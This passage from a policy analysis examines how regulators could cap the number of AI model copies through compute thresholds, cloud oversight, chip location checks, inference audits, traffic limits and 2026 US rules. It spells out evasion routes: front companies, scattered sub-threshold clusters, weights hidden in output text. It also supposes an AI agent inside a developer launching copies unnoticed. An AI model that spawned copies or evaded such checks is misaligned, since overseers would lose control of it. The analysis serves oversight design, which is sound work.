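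Cloud companies could enforce a limit on each customer, since they can close accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how these companies could act as intermediaries for regulators by verifying customers' identities, classifying their workloads and accounting for the compute they use. A limit of 1,000 H100e per customer would allow each about 15,000 workers at the central ratio of 14.6 per H100e. But a customer with ten front companies could have ten times as many, so identity checks would have to identify each company's real owners.

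Monitoring by cloud providers works less well when the developer's own company owns the chips. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI had about 3.2 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, enough for 47 million AI workers. They relied mostly on their own companies' chips, so there was usually no outside cloud provider to check them.

Location checks could reveal when a chip is not where authorities expect it to be. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known site. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. A cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up, although anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else. These checks could reduce chip smuggling, but they would not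 limit what a chip in an approved place runs.

If chips are in a known place, an inspector could check that a server runs only the inference its operator declares. The operator would record the model, input and output for each request. The inspector would then rerun a random sample of the requests on trusted hardware and compare the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. Rerunning one request in 10,000 would take little computing power, about 48 H100e for OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025.

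This test confirms that declared work is genuine, but it can't detect work that the operator left out of the records. Detecting omitted work would require compute accounting. Together, the two checks could keep hidden copies off a server, but they would not limit the number of declared copies unless somebody also set a quota.

Limits on network traffic would mainly stop a model's weights from leaving a data centre. Over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model's weights in less than three minutes. A server with eight H100s, working at OpenAI's 2025 rate, writes only about 1.3 gigabytes of text a day. If its operator limited outgoing traffic to that amount, copying the weights would take more than a year.

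A traffic limit would have to apply to each server separately, because OpenAI's whole fleet produced about 76 terabytes of text a day. A thief who could hide pieces of the weights in all of that text would need less than ten minutes to get them out. A traffic limit also would not restrict copies that stay inside the data centre, where the weights already are.

### Room beneath a threshold

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100e because very few individuals own that much hardware and because a smaller cluster would be too slow for large training runs. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full 16-bit speed to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run.

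Running copies is much easier at this scale. At the central ratio, a cluster of 16 H100e could host about 230 workers, or 16 to 96 if they ran on the frontier models of 2026. Someone who bought 625 such clusters for about $310 million would have 10,000 H100e, enough to host 146,000 workers at the central ratio.

The treaty would make this difficult. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. The buyer would therefore have to spread the 625 clusters over separate sites and hide any cooperation between them.

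Separation is a serious obstacle to training, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data. But AI workers can cooperate by sending each other text. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 16 H100e would write about 7,400 tokens a second, or about a quarter of a megabit per second, which is about a hundred-thousandth of the treaty's bandwidth limit. Inspectors would need to find the clusters and then show that they were working together. Baker and colleagues say that verification would have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips, among other things.

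The treaty's limit on memory would restrict the largest models more than its limit on calculation would. An unmonitored cluster could have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Dean's model with 10 trillion parameters would not fit, because its weights alone need 5,000 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model would leave 780 gigabytes for sessions, enough for 18 sessions of 128,000 tokens if each used as much memory as in Llama 3 70B. Newer models use less memory per token, so they could run more sessions.

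A US export rule of November 2026 sets a higher threshold, but only for computing capacity that data centres provide to companies from China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed it. The table compares this figure with the MIRI threshold and with the reporting threshold in the rescinded US executive order of 2023.

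| Threshold | H100e | Workers at 14.6 per H100e | Frontier workers, at 1 to 6 per H100e | Sites of this size needed for 10 million workers at 14.6 per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 | 230 | 16 to 96 | 43,000 |
| US export rule, 2026 | 758 | 11,000 | 760 to 4,500 | 900 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 50,000 | 740,000 | 50,000 to 300,000 | 14 |

A low threshold makes a large hidden population much harder to organise. Hiding 43,000 sites would take an enormous organisation, whereas a well-funded group could conceivably hide 14. But a threshold for each site does not limit the total. Suppose the US rule applied to every customer in the world, and one customer rented just under the limit from each of 200 unconnected data-centre companies. The customer would have about 150,000 H100e, enough for 2.2 million workers. The companies would have to pool their records to prevent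 this.

### How a cap loosens over time

A fixed cap on chips allows more workers as models and software become more efficient. The table assumes that the number of workers per H100e triples every year.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers under a cap of 10,000 H100e | 146,000 | 440,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cap that would hold the number at 146,000 | 10,000 H100e | 3,300 H100e | 1,100 H100e |
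| MIRI threshold, reduced at the same rate | 16 H100e | 5.3 H100e | 1.8 H100e |

After two years, keeping the number of workers constant would require a MIRI threshold lower than the capacity of one B300 chip. A rule about clusters could not then do this, because a single chip would be over the limit.

The true rate may be higher for jobs that older models could already do, and zero or negative for workers that always use the best model. A regulator worried about a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to break into servers, should plan for the higher rate, because once a model has that skill, later efficiency gains let the same chips run more copies of it.

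Scher and colleagues face the same problem with training. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cluster size that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the researchers consider monitoring those morally undesirable. They would therefore ban research that makes frontier models more capable or easier to train.

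Such a ban might not stop the number of copies from growing. The treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Improvements to the software that batches sessions or stores their history also leave the parameters unchanged, so they could continue unless another clause covered them.

The treaty allows the head of its technical body to lower the threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, both approved it.

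Replacing old chips with new ones can also allow more agents under the same cap. The US rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), as Dean does. A data centre could stay under the limit with 757 H200s or 222 B300s. At NVIDIA's measured rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200s could serve about 1,060 agents at once and the B300s about 12,800, or twelve times as many.

### Capping chips, copies or tokens

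Outsiders can check a cap on chips by counting hardware, without reading anybody's prompts, and the owner cannot quickly make more chips. The cap's weakness is that the number of AI workers per chip varies so much.

A cap on copies seems more direct, but operators could evade it by running fewer copies faster. A law that allowed only 1,000 copies would permit Dean's fast arrangement, which does the work of about 490,000 people. A cap would have to limit speed as well as number, and regulators would have to agree on when two sessions count as one copy.

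A cap on tokens comes closer to measuring work. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 10,000 H100e would produce about 400 billion tokens a day. A cap at that level would allow between 50,000 and 500,000 workers if each used tokens at GPT-5's rate on software tasks. An operator could not get around the cap by running copies faster, but could do so by using a larger model that did more with each token. Only someone with access to the operator's systems could count the tokens, and the count would be worthless if the operator or the copies themselves could alter it.

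A regulator could combine the caps by setting a chip limit that outsiders can verify and a token quota for each registered site. The chip limit would still restrict the workforce if someone falsified the token counts, and the quota could stay the same when the operator installed more efficient chips.

### What the law covered in late 2026

The US rule is the closest existing law to a limit on running copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued it to stop companies from avoiding restrictions on chip exports by renting the chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides more than 12 million TPP to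 companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule covers inference as well as training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers also need a licence when somebody uses the computing power to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Recommendation engines are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

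Chip sellers must ask for evidence that a foreign data centre has checked who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes the seller knows about the restricted use unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies to access through intermediaries and to chips already installed abroad whose use later changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

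These checks could help to trace a covert population, but most such populations would fall outside the rule. National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, which hold most of the world's AI computing. It also doesn't restrict an American or European customer who runs unauthorised copies abroad. A data centre that already exceeded the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would stop it from getting new chips but not from using the ones it had.

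The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export and so was outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

The same rule removed a January 2025 control on the export of some AI models' weights, a control the government had never enforced. Without it, US export law regulates the chips that copies run on more closely than the weights needed to make them.

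Congress was close to passing a law on the location of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

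The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose signals that verify a chip's location or accept periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an audit unless inspectors came at random or at very short notice. More advanced mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The committee's version would not require a remote off switch, so it would help authorities find chips but would not let them stop what the chips were running.

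Nvidia's trade association called requirements to track chips' locations "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible.

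The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also set compute thresholds, but for training. As enacted in 2024, the EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws place duties on developers, but neither limits how many copies they run. California's law requires large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could include risks from running many copies.

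### Objections to a limit

Checks on inference could expose private information, because an inspector who reruns requests may see medical records, trade secrets or political opinions. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors examine training data on site, under supervision, and without taking storage devices away. The same safeguards could work for inference. A sealed machine could also repeat the requests and report only whether the answers matched. This would protect privacy better, but it would not show whether an agent was using a genuine request to attack another company.

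Governments could also use the monitoring system to control their own people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Their argument depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect, so someone who expects only a large workforce of ordinary AI agents has less reason to accept the same inspection powers.

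A low threshold would burden many harmless users. A single server with eight B200 chips exceeds the MIRI limit, so a university or small company that bought one would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A threshold of 1,000 H100e would spare most of these users, but it would leave room for about 15,000 AI workers at every unmonitored site.

A limit would be hardest to enforce against a government, which controls the police and the registry on its own territory. A secret site with 100,000 H100e could host about 1.5 million workers and would draw around 110 megawatts. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them once they saw AI's strategic importance. Under their proposed treaty, the US and China would use their own intelligence services to check each other, and would respond to a forbidden project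 with sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt it. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

Insiders pose a different problem because they may have valid accounts and permission to start new sessions. Rewards for whistleblowers could help when people are involved. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports, but it covers only export violations. If an AI agent inside a developer started the copies, there might be no whistleblower. The developer could require a second person to approve any large group of new sessions, and the cloud company could keep its own count and be ready to cut the power.

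Chips already sold may be the largest gap in monitoring. If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, its first requirements could take effect as late as December 2027. If sales follow recent trends and the share of the world's chips outside the United States stays at its 2026 level of 30 per cent, chips equivalent to between 26 and 39 million H100s will already be abroad by then.

One reply is that new chips will soon provide most of the world's computing, so it's enough to monitor those. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, however small their share of the total. Software could bring some older chips under supervision, but an owner with something to hide could refuse to install it, and inspectors would then have to find the chips.
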